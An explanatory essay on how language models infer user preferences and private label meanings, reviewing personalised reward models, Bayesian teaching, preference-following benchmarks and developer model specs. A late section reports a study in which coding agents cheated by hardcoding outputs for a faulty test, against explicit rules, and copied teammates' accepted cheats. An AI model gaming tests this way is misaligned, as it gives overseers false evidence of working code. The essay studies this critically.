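In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues tested whether models trained this way use the labels on those past choices. They built reward models from a 0.5-billion-weight Qwen model and a 1-billion-weight Llama model, and gave them four past choices by a simulated user. In the simplest of three datasets, one type of user always prefers the more helpful response and the other always prefers the more honest one.

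The researchers then swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in some or all of the past pairs, leaving the texts unchanged. They kept only swaps where, for the new request, every simulated user who fitted the new labels would prefer the other response. A model that followed the labels perfectly would therefore change its answer every time. On average, only 14.05% of the initially correct predictions changed.

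The models had made some use of the past choices. On the dataset with two types of user, a Qwen model trained without them got 48.44% of its training comparisons right, and one trained with them got 97.06%. For Llama, the figures were 49.55% and 99.81%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned a shortcut from the texts, such as which questions the user had asked before, without linking each label to its response.

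Accuracy on new comparisons supports this explanation. It was only 53.33% for Qwen and 51.88% for Llama, so almost nothing the models had gained from the past choices in training helped with new comparisons. In the dataset, all the past choices came from a shared pool of 100 pairs, so only the labels showed which type of user had made them. But there are about 3.9 million ways to pick four pairs from 100, and the training set had only 7,516 comparisons. A particular set of four could therefore have identified a comparison whose answer the model had memorised.

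In ordinary use, a model could infer from a user's past requests that she runs a shop, and then predict that she has a typical shopkeeper's taste. This would often work, but it would fail where her taste is unusual, which is where she most needs the model to learn from her choices.

Telling the model to use the labels did not reliably help. The researchers added an instruction, during both training and testing, to compare the chosen and rejected responses and infer what the user liked. Qwen's flip rate rose from 6.83% to 8.98% with two types of user, but with four types it fell from 20.82% to 8.17% and accuracy fell by nearly two points.

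These models were very small and were trained to output a score instead of text. Small models also used labels less than large ones in several of the experiments with ordinary classification tasks. The result gives reason for caution about one way of building personalised reward models, but it does not show that a leading chat model would fail in the same way.

### Writing the choices into the weights

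As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose a form of test-time training, which changes some of a model's weights while it is in use. This is not in-context learning, because each user gets their own version of those weights.

For each past choice, the method takes the numbers that a layer computes at the end of the chosen response, *k*⁺, and at the end of the rejected one, *k*⁻. It also uses a vector *v*, which points in a direction associated with high rewards. It then changes the layer's weights *W* to

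*W* + η*v*(*k*⁺ − *k*⁻)ᵀ,

where η sets the size of the step. When the layer later processes a new response with numbers *k*, the change adds η*v* multiplied by the dot product (*k*⁺ − *k*⁻) · *k*. The new response therefore gains reward if it resembles the chosen response more than the rejected one, and loses reward if the opposite is true.

Suppose *k* has only two entries, for warmth and length. The owner chose a draft with *k*⁺ = (2, 1) over one with *k*⁻ = (0, 1), so the difference is (2, 0). The dot product with this difference is 6 for a new draft with *k* = (3, 1) and 2 for a cooler one with *k* = (1, 1), so the warmer draft gains more. If she had made the opposite choice, the difference would be (−2, 0) and the products −6 and −2, so the cooler draft's product would be higher by the same amount.

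Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the update, because *k*⁻ − *k*⁺ = −(*k*⁺ − *k*⁻). Wang and colleagues prove that, in a model with one layer of this kind, reversing every past choice exactly reverses their effect on the gap between two new responses. The prediction may still stay the same. If one draft initially leads by 0.5 and the owner's real choices add 0.3 to that gap, the draft leads by 0.8. With the reversed choices it still leads, by 0.2.

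In the reversal test, the new method had an average flip rate of 77.81%, compared with 14.05% for putting past choices in the prompt. It was also more accurate. The table gives the results for the Qwen model. In the last dataset, PersonalLLM, each simulated user's taste is a different mixture of ten existing reward models.

| Method | Two types of user | Four types of user | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
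| One reward model for everyone | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Past choices in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| An earlier method that tunes weights for each user | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| The new method | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

On two of the three datasets, much of the improvement over the prompt came simply from adapting weights, which the earlier method also did. The form of the update also mattered, as accuracy with two types of user fell to 50.1% when the researchers replaced it with one designed for predicting the next word. Once the weights had changed, putting the past choices back into the prompt made almost no difference.

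*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead encodes a user's choices as a small set of numbers that the reward model uses. The method consistently beat earlier ones in the paper's own experiments but scored only 50 to 59% in those by Wang and colleagues, so its benefit may depend on the dataset.

### Learning how much each feature matters

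Another approach is to describe responses by a few features and learn how much each one matters to the user. In Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025), in *FaST*, every user answers the same questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions, choosing one of several responses each time. GPT-4o reads the questions and responses, without anyone's answers, and proposes 20 features, such as how humorous a response is. A smaller model scores every response from 1 to 5 on each feature. The only thing left to learn about a user is one weight per feature:

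reward = Σ (user's weight for a feature × response's score on it), summed over features.

The weights can express a trade-off. If the shop owner's weight is 2 for warmth and −1 for length, a draft scoring 4 for warmth and 5 for length gets a reward of 3. A draft scoring 3 for warmth and 2 for length gets a reward of 4, so she should prefer it even though it is less warm. With two responses per question, reversing all her choices would reverse the sign of every fitted weight.

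Thonet and colleagues found that their approach worked best overall among the methods they compared, which included putting all of a user's training choices in a prompt. But the users were simulated, and one of the two datasets defined them by just three aspects of style (expertise, detail and tone). Weights over features suit such users well, though they would be less useful if a user rejected drafts for a reason that none of the 20 features captured.

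Shen and colleagues train several reward models together on ordinary comparisons, without naming features, so that each model comes to represent a different pattern of preferences. They give each model a weight that depends on the request. After a new choice, they multiply each model's weight by *p*^(1/τ), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to that choice, and rescale the weights to add up to 1. If τ is 1, this is Bayes' rule, and two equally weighted models that gave probabilities of 90% and 30% to the choice would end up with weights of 75% and 25%. A small network then learns to predict such weights for new requests.

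### Five rounds of flight bookings

Chat models can also make recommendations directly, without a separate reward model. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a simulated user who books flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each feature, a user has a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference, and there are 624 possible users.

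After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights. They compared it with an exact Bayesian calculation, which starts by treating all users as equally likely and updates their probabilities after each choice. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Who recommends | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9 billion weights) | 37% | 37% |
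| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 (70 billion weights) | 45% | 58% |
| People, tested on 48 of the users | 39% | 47% |
| Exact Bayesian calculation | 58% | 81% |

Most models learned little after the first choice. Neither asking them to reason step by step nor extending the task to 30 rounds helped much. Llama 3 70B was the main exception, and it improved more than the human participants did.

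Qiu and colleagues then trained three smaller models on two sets of example conversations. In one set, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, it recommended the flight chosen by the Bayesian calculation, which was often wrong in the early rounds. They called training on this second set Bayesian teaching. After five rounds, Gemma 2 reached 61% accuracy when trained on the first set and 76% with Bayesian teaching.

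Bayesian recommendations make better training material than correct answers, even though they are sometimes wrong. In the first round nobody could know what the user wants, so a correct recommendation is partly luck, and a model cannot learn anything general from it. The Bayesian recommendation is always the best guess from the evidence so far, which a model can learn to imitate. The skill also transferred to other tasks. Gemma 2's accuracy rose from 37% to 66% at recommending hotels, which it had not been trained on, and from 54% to 73% on a shopping task with real products.

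When 500 real people acted as the user, the untrained models did well after one round but did not improve after that. Most people have predictable preferences, such as for cheaper flights, so the models could do well from their priors alone. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes the models as defaulting to simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. The trained models improved from round to round. They even did better than the Bayesian calculation, probably because real people's choices did not always match their stated preferences.

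### Forming a belief and using it

A model that makes good recommendations may have worked out what the user wants or learned some other way to choose. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the trained Gemma models from the flight task to find out which they had done. The model with Bayesian training agreed with the exact calculation on 84% of its recommendations, and the model trained on correct answers agreed on 69%. When the Bayesian-trained model disagreed, it leaned more towards the calculation's second choice than the other model did.

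The researchers used hidden states from the middle layers to estimate what each trained model had inferred about the user's taste. The estimates were closer to the Bayesian answer in the model with Bayesian training, and the untrained model had no comparable signal. Inserting a different belief changed the recommendations somewhat. When the researchers transferred beliefs from the model with Bayesian training into the other trained model, its recommendations improved but were still not as good as those of the first model. A model therefore needed both a correct belief about the user and the ability to use it well.

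Other experiments also suggest that models can infer a user's preferences without making full use of them. *BayesBench* includes a task in which models see a user's ratings of films, with neutral labels in place of titles and genres. The models could often infer which type of user had given the ratings, but did not reliably use this to predict new ratings. Telling them the user's type helped some models. In the flight task, Qiu and colleagues asked models to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5, then calculated recommendations from those ratings. This generally worked better than asking the models for a recommendation directly.

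A tool could therefore leave the calculation to ordinary software. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) gets initial expectations about a user from a language model, then updates them with a separate Bayesian method as the user makes choices. Putting the choices in the language model's prompt instead was never significantly better, and on some datasets accuracy was up to 17 points lower.

Newer models that reason before answering may need less help. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models updated their beliefs poorly without reasoning, while recent ones with reasoning came close to exact Bayesian answers in a game of twenty questions. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), GPT-5 gathered evidence for 15 rounds and then chose one of four options. Given that evidence, the option it chose had an average probability of 52% without extended reasoning and 80% with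 it. Neither task involved a person's preferences, though inferring preferences also requires forming a belief from scattered evidence.

### Showing a preference or stating it

A user who can describe her preferences might not need to make any choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared descriptions with choices in a study of 267 people. Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, which had different prizes and odds, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. They then chose from 13 new pairs, and the researchers checked how many of these choices Claude Opus 4.5 could predict.

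Claude predicted 65% of the choices with no information about the person, 71% with the written instructions, and 74% with the 13 earlier choices. A standard economic model fitted to those 13 choices predicted 75%, so Claude used them about as well as a method designed for the purpose. This is some of the best evidence that a recent chat model, given time to reason, can learn a real person's preferences from a few choices. However, the lotteries had clear numbers, and most of Claude's accuracy came from knowing how people in general choose.

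Two past choices from the harder questions worked as well as the written instructions. Two from easy questions, where nearly everyone would choose the same lottery, raised accuracy only to 68%. Similarly, the shop owner's most useful tags were those that differed from ordinary usage.

People's instructions were weak because of what they wrote, not because they used words. When Claude wrote instructions based on a person's 13 choices, a second copy of Claude that saw only those instructions predicted 73% of that person's new choices. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's. People were also poor at judging which method was more accurate for them. Excluding ties, 56% chose correctly, which is not clearly better than chance.

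Results with GPT-5.4 were similar, except when a person's instructions and past choices pointed to different lotteries. In those cases, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. An owner who asks for formal replies but keeps sending the friendly ones might therefore get different drafts from different assistants.

### Keeping to a preference later in the conversation

A model may identify a user's preference and still not follow it. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, introduced PrefEval, a test in which a user mentions a preference and, after some unrelated conversation, asks a question whose generic answer would conflict with that preference. For example, a user might say she dislikes jazz and later ask what to do in New Orleans.

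Most models respected the preference less than 10% of the time when there were ten unrelated exchanges in between. The table shows results for three of the strongest models of the time on questions about restaurants. The "reminder" columns show results when the researchers added a sentence telling the model to consider the user's earlier preferences.

| Model | 10 exchanges | 10, with reminder | 300 exchanges | 300, with reminder |
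|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

After ten exchanges, Gemini could evidently still find the preference when reminded to look for it, so its main problem was not applying it unprompted. After 300 exchanges, the reminder no longer helped Gemini or Claude, which suggests that they could not find the preference at all. The reasoning model o1-preview found it almost every time, but only when reminded. Preferences that users revealed through choices or in passing were harder to follow than those they stated outright.

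Models were more likely to follow a user's first preference when the user mentioned others later in the conversation, even on unrelated topics. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the added preferences draw more attention to the user's preferences in general. They also trained a small Mistral model on some of the topics, and it then did much better on topics it had not seen.

These models are now old, but *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found some of the same weaknesses in newer ones, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The histories written for its 100 simulated users expressed preferences in forms ranging from plain statements to hints spread over several conversations. Scores fell as the hints became subtler and as the history grew from about 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. GPT-5 scored higher than most of the other models, but its score also fell the most, perhaps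 because the others made little use of preferences to begin with.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether models could extend a preference to a new area. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free, environmentally friendly cosmetics may want similar cleaning products. All the models did worse on these questions than on the original preferences. A reminder helped, but GPT-5 still scored lower with one than it had on the original preferences without one.

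### How well labels stand in for preferences

Only the shop owner knows what "plum" means, but she uses "preferred" in its ordinary sense and differs from other people only in which replies she prefers. Learning her taste is therefore more like learning where she draws the line between preferred and not preferred than learning a new word. A model that follows flipped tags perfectly could still be poor at predicting which draft she will send.

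A model also has far more to learn about a user's preferences than about swapped tags. One reliable example can settle whether two tags are swapped, and even five tags allow only 120 arrangements. The flight task has 624 possible users, even with only four features and a coarse scale. Five choices among three flights have at most 243 possible outcomes, so they cannot identify every user, and even the exact calculation reached only 81%. A preference also has no single crossover point, because a few choices may show how the user views price but nothing about how she views stopovers.

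The findings about priors do apply to labelling. Some models did well with real people in the flight task without learning anything about them, just as some models score well on ordinary labels without using the examples. In both cases, researchers can detect learning only by testing people whose answers are unusual or by reversing the labels. The reversal test of Wang and colleagues has an advantage over flipped sentiment labels because its reversed choices describe another plausible user, rather than someone who calls good films bad.

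Training also helps in both settings. Symbol tuning taught models to learn arbitrary labels from examples, and Bayesian teaching taught them to learn tastes from choices, including in areas they had not trained on. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) found that training models to use a teacher's corrections in mathematics also improved their use of feedback in programming and puzzles. Those tasks have answers that software can check, whereas questions of taste usually don't.

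Advice about definitions applies less well to preferences. The owner can fully explain in one sentence how she has swapped two tags, and the strongest models then follow the explanation nearly every time. She may be unable to describe her taste in replies as fully, and even a plain request can be ambiguous. Klissarov and colleagues describe a user who wrote "be concise" after each of two leading models had given a long explanation. One model rewrote its explanation more briefly, and the other only promised to be brief in future.

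A user's past choices can leave her reasons unclear. If a user keeps sending the shorter of two drafts, she may dislike long messages, or she may be avoiding refund promises that appeared only in the longer drafts. Both explanations fit her choices so far, and more choices of the same kind would not show which is right. The model would have to offer her a short draft that promises a refund and a long one that does not, or ask her why she chose as she did.

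## Harmful and mistaken conventions

Once a model has worked out what a user means by her labels, it seems obvious that it should use them her way. This assumes that the user can decide what her labels mean, and that following her meanings changes only how the model expresses its answers, not what it concludes. If both assumptions hold, a model that insists on the usual meanings protects nobody and gives the user tags she can't use.

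The first premise is strong when one person invents a label and only she reads it. No fact about the world makes "plum" the wrong word for a pressing message. Lawyers use the same freedom when they define "Trademarks" as the names listed in an exhibit. The premise weakens when other people share the label. If the shop owner has two employees who also use "urgent", she can change its meaning in her own notes, but all three depend on it in the shared inbox.

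The second premise holds for some conventions and fails for others.

### Renaming, redrawing and triggering

If the shop owner swaps "urgent" and "routine", the model still has to judge which messages are pressing. Write *j*(*x*) for its judgement of message *x* and *n* for the rule that turns a judgement into a tag, so the tag is *n*(*j*(*x*)). As long as *n* gives each class a different name, it has an inverse, and

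*j*(*x*) = *n*⁻¹(tag).

Anyone who knows about the swap can therefore recover the model's judgement. The model is also not lying when it calls a pressing message "routine". *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, discusses a similar case. A model that explains the meaning of a tarot card does not deceive anyone about whether tarot works, because the context makes clear that it is answering within the practice. The user can still ask what the model thinks of tarot.

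Translating the labels back works only if the model follows the convention consistently. After eight flipped examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used the flipped meanings about half the time and the ordinary meanings otherwise, so its labels carried almost no information, even though it could distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones. The labels would have been more useful if the model had ignored the convention completely, because the user could then have swapped them herself.

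Redrawing a label's boundary loses information even when the model makes no mistakes. Suppose 20 of the owner's 100 messages are pressing, and 8 of those are about money. Ordinary usage gives 20 "urgent" tags and 80 "routine" ones. If she reserves "urgent" for pressing messages about money, she gets 8 "urgent" tags and 92 "routine" ones. The other 12 pressing messages, including the one about the projector, are now among the 92, and a key to the labels can't identify them.

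The second premise is false here, because the convention changes which customers get a quick answer. The owner may still be entitled to her rule, but the argument for following it now depends on her authority over her own business rather than on the claim that only the wording has changed. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect users' decisions that are theirs to make, while remaining free to voice concerns. A model could tag the projector message "routine", as she asked, and mention that the customer's talk starts in an hour.

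A user's authority over her labels does not extend to facts. Someone sorting news reports might use "accurate" only for those she agrees with. This is harmless in her own notes, but if she later asks the model which reports are accurate, the answer could present her opinions as facts. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a model's tone and style may shift with hints from the context, but its truthfulness and objectivity should change only on explicit instruction, so that the change stays visible. Labelled examples are a kind of hint, so on a natural reading of this rule, a few of them could teach a model a user's tags or preferred tone, but not a new standard of accuracy.

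The second premise fails most seriously when a label triggers an action or reaches people who don't know the convention. For example, a moderator might tag posts "safe" once she has dealt with them, including threats she has reported to the police. At first, only she reads the tags. Then her company connects the queue to software that publishes every post tagged "safe". If a model has learned her convention from her old tags, it will tag reported threats "safe" and the software will publish them.

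The moderator could translate all those tags correctly, but the software and the site's readers don't have her key. A harmless convention can therefore become dangerous without any change in the labels or the model. Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. They want it to weigh, among other factors, how severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it affects and whether those people consented. A misleading tag in a private inbox does little harm by any of these measures, whereas a published threat could do a lot.

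The moderator may also have no convention, and may instead have misunderstood what her company means by "safe" or made a slip. "Mark the threats as safe" could state a private meaning, or it could be "Do not mark the threats as safe" with two words missing. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, says that when a user may have left out a "not" or contradicted herself, the model should lean towards asking for confirmation before doing anything that could have serious consequences.

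### When the usual meaning does the harm

Keeping to the ordinary meaning of a label can cause harm that the user's private meaning would prevent. For example, a user with a severe nut allergy might tag foods "safe" only if they come from a nut-free kitchen. Most people would call a plain biscuit safe, so a model that keeps the ordinary meaning could give that tag to a biscuit that might put her in hospital.

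A model that relies too heavily on its prior also keeps making mistakes about the same people. If one user in a hundred has a private meaning for some word, a model that always uses the ordinary meaning will be right about the other 99. Its average score will be high, but it will fail the remaining user whenever the two meanings differ. The personalised reward models that rarely changed their predictions when researchers reversed a user's past choices would have this fault.

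Many unusual meanings are legitimate. For a person who walks with difficulty, a "short walk" may be fifty metres. Friends may use an insult affectionately, and a model that tags their messages as abusive applies other people's standards to their conversation. A user who has to give up her own words to get useful answers carries a burden that people with ordinary usage don't.

OpenAI deliberately builds in some of this prior. In the 2025 *Model Spec*, it asks its models to assume that users have goals and preferences like those of an average, reasonable person, partly so that the models don't ask trivial questions. This is a sensible default, and OpenAI intends explicit or implicit instructions to override it. The experiments with flipped labels and reversed preferences show that models don't always set their prior aside when they should.

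The problem gets worse when a model has many users. Askell and colleagues worry that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could make their views more alike. Their concern is about opinions, but it also applies to vocabulary, since a model that interprets everyone's words by majority usage puts steady pressure on people to write that way. Askell and colleagues also reject the idea that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe.

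### Who may change what

Developers face the same conflict whenever they adapt a model to individual users. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Personalisation within bounds* that people can legitimately disagree about language, conversational norms and values. Learning from each user may therefore make models serve each of them better, but it also brings risks for individuals and society. Kirk and colleagues propose a three-tier framework in which users personalise a model within limits set by organisations and by national or supranational authorities.

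A user, a company or the law can define a label. A shop owner decides what her private label "plum" means. A company decides what "safe" means in its website's moderation queue, and in many countries the law defines "gluten-free" on a packet of biscuits. A user can keep a private meaning for "gluten-free" in her own recipe notes, but a model should not use that meaning when writing her product labels.

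*A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025), which draws on later work by Kirk and colleagues, describes two risks to society. People with more technical skill and resources may get most of the benefit, and personalised content may create echo chambers and fragment public debate. An invented tag for customer messages is unlikely to create an echo chamber, but a user could create one with a single label if she teaches a model that "reliable" means "agrees with me" and then asks it to choose her news. The risk of unequal benefit applies even to harmless conventions, because the lottery study by Ellis and Huang suggests that people who can explain their rules clearly will get better results.

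OpenAI and Anthropic both use layers of permission. OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* ranks the company's fixed rules first, followed by its adjustable system rules, the instructions of developers who build products on its models, and those of users. Below these are guidelines that context alone can override. A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, for example, implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. Anthropic lets operators, the businesses that build on Claude, adjust the model's behaviour within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust it further within the operator's limits.

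Under either arrangement, the shop owner could rename her tags as she liked. The moderator probably could not redefine "safe" if her company had fixed its meaning in the tool's instructions. Some people use examples to try to get a model to ignore its safeguards, and both companies set some limits that no user is allowed to change.

Askell and colleagues also want Claude to be warier of instructions that unlock behaviour it would normally avoid than of instructions that make it more conservative. The same rule could apply to the two private meanings of "safe". The woman with the allergy narrows the word and so asks for more caution, while the moderator widens it to include threats. A model could therefore reasonably accept the woman's meaning on much weaker evidence than the moderator's.

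A model must also decide what to do when a later message seems to contradict a convention. OpenAI says that a later instruction generally replaces a conflicting one from the same source, but that the model should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant if it can't tell whether the user has changed the subject. Askell and colleagues also give later instructions precedence in most cases, but make an exception when a user sets up a game whose rules govern her later messages.

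A stated convention is much like a game of this kind. The rule "When I write 'routine', I mean it needs an answer today" is supposed to control how the model reads everything that follows. A later remark that uses one of the tags in its ordinary sense should not cancel the rule, but in Goworek and Dubossarsky's experiment a single such sentence was enough to cancel it.

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe, and the documents also change. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists revisions to the *Model Spec* in December 2025 and August 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces the company's announcement of a larger revision on 29 October 2026, which reorganised the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency. The revision also added guidance on memory and personalisation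 and adjusted some defaults, so a default from 2025 may no longer apply.

### How an accepted cheat spreads

If a user teaches a model one bad habit, the model may also apply it where she didn't intend. Some evidence comes from AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as a file editor. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether agents copy one another's reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how software grades the work.

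The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. They were not allowed to tamper with the tests or write code that singled out test inputs, and they had to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the problem, or it could cheat, for example, by writing code that recognised the faulty test's input and returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

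Working alone, GPT-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put copies of it in teams of 4 or 16, with a shared record of each teammate's code from the previous round. The record marked code that passed the visible tests as "accepted" and the rest as "rejected". When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

These two figures exaggerate the effect of seeing a cheat. The teams produced their own records, so the agents who saw cheats were more likely to be working on problems that invited cheating. Vaid avoided this in other experiments by planting the cheats. The table shows how often three models cheated when the record contained zero, one or three accepted cheats.

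| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example changed the behaviour of most of these agents, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. How the models rank may depend on the setting. Vaid cites another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

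An accepted cheat could influence an agent by suggesting that cheating is permitted or by showing how to do it. Vaid found support for both. Adding a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%, although the code was the same. But agents also copied cheats that nobody had approved. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated.

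One sentence in the instructions defined "accepted" code as code that passed the visible tests, which is much narrower than approval. In their written reasoning, agents often took the word to mean approval, writing for example that the approach "was deemed acceptable". This looks like another case in which a word's usual meaning overrode a stated definition. The evidence is not clear-cut, though, because the definition also encouraged cheating. Of 68 agents working alone that read only that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. Some agents may have understood the definition and cheated to get their code accepted.

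Cheating also carried over to new problems. Agents first solved one problem with an accepted cheat in view, then received a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation. On the second problem, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose record had been empty the first time. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%, so most of the effect seems to have depended on having the full conversation in the prompt.

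In a larger test, Vaid arranged agents in networks of 256, where each could see six neighbours' unlabelled code. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. On the other, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so a visible bad example does not always spread, even among copies of a model that readily copied cheats elsewhere.

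Copied cheating differs from a labelling convention because the agents broke an explicit rule, which a user does not do by calling pressing messages "plum". The examples also came from teammates, who had no authority to change the instructions, and contained working code as well as a label. These results give no evidence that harmless renaming leads to harmful behaviour.

The experiments are closer to a convention that contains a harmful judgement, such as tagging threats "safe". In the experiments, as with such a convention, a few labelled examples change what a model does without changing its weights. But neither study tested whether a narrow habit picked up from a prompt makes a model behave badly in unrelated tasks. Vaid's agents carried one kind of cheating from one programming problem to another, and Bigelow and colleagues took the new questions in their persona experiments from the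 same set as the examples. Vaid cites evidence that reward hacking learned in training can lead to bad behaviour in unrelated tasks, but training changes the weights, and the effect lasts beyond the conversation.

### Restating, asking and keeping both labels

The simplest way to prevent misunderstandings is to restate the convention. In the translation study by Wu, Court and Elsner, this helped when the restatement came after the sentence to be translated. Reminders also helped models follow a user's preferences, though they mostly didn't help in very long conversations.

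The model can also do the restating. OpenAI asks its models to state their assumptions when a user's intent is unclear. A line such as "I'm using 'routine' for messages that need an answer today" would let the shop owner catch a mistake before it affected a hundred tags. Other readers of the conversation would also see that the word has a private meaning.

Correcting a harmful pattern is harder once the examples carry some sign of approval. Vaid had an honest agent post a warning in the team's chat that named the faulty test and the rule. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted. In a test with unlabelled records that contained one cheater, 61 out of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one and 2 with two. Unlike a warning in the chat, an honest agent's note inside the record barely changed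 how many agents copied the cheat.

If a user discovers that her examples have taught a model something harmful, she should correct the labels on those examples as well as tell the model to stop. She could also start a new conversation with only the examples she still wants, since most of the carry-over disappeared when a new agent took over from notes. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops them from spreading.

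When the evidence is mixed, the model can ask the user what she means by a label. Let *p* be the probability that she has a private meaning. Keeping the usual meaning has an expected loss of *p* times the loss from wrongly ignoring her convention. Adopting the private meaning has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) times the loss from wrongly assuming one. The model should ask if asking would cause a smaller loss than either choice.

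In the earlier example of Bayesian updating, each pressing message tagged "routine" multiplied the odds of a private meaning by nine. Suppose that when only the owner reads the tags, a mistake in either direction has a loss of 1 and asking a question has a loss of 0.2. When a tag triggers an action, suppose that wrongly assuming a private meaning has a loss of 99 and the other losses stay the same.

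| Pressing messages tagged "routine" | Probability of a private meaning | Only the owner reads the tags | The tags trigger an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5% | keep the usual meaning | keep the usual meaning |
| 3 | 42% | ask | ask |
| 4 | 87% | adopt hers | ask |
| 5 | 98.3% | adopt hers | ask |
| 6 | 99.8% | adopt hers | adopt hers |

With these invented penalties, asking one question is worthwhile over a short range of evidence for private tags and a longer range for tags that trigger an action. The crossover point, where the two meanings are equally probable, is therefore the right place to switch only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

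Current models may not ask at the right moments. In the block-building game of Bila and colleagues, none of the models adjusted its questions to the speaker. A model's confidence is also an unreliable guide to when it should ask, since the models in the toxicity study were about as confident with a mismatched definition as with the right one. A tool could decide when to ask from more concrete signs, such as two similar messages with different tags, or a tag that is about to trigger something irreversible. Askell and colleagues warn that too many clarifying questions on simple tasks can make a model annoying and less useful.

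Another remedy is to keep the usual label alongside the user's. The projector message would get the tag "routine" and a second field reading "usually urgent". The 12 pressing messages among the 92 routine ones would all have that second field, so the distinction lost by redrawing the boundary would be restored. Other people could read the ordinary label, and software could act on it. In the moderation queue, the moderator would see her own label, "safe", while the publishing software checked a field that used the company's definition.

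The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Researchers who looked inside small models found that the usual meanings of labels remained active even when the answers followed flipped examples, so the models appear to have the information needed for both labels. But writing the ordinary label next to each private one adds examples of the ordinary usage to the prompt, which could weaken the convention. A tool can avoid this by asking for the ordinary label in a separate conversation that doesn't contain the owner's examples. If her convention redraws a category's boundary, she could first check the messages where the two labels differ, because those are the ones her rule affects.
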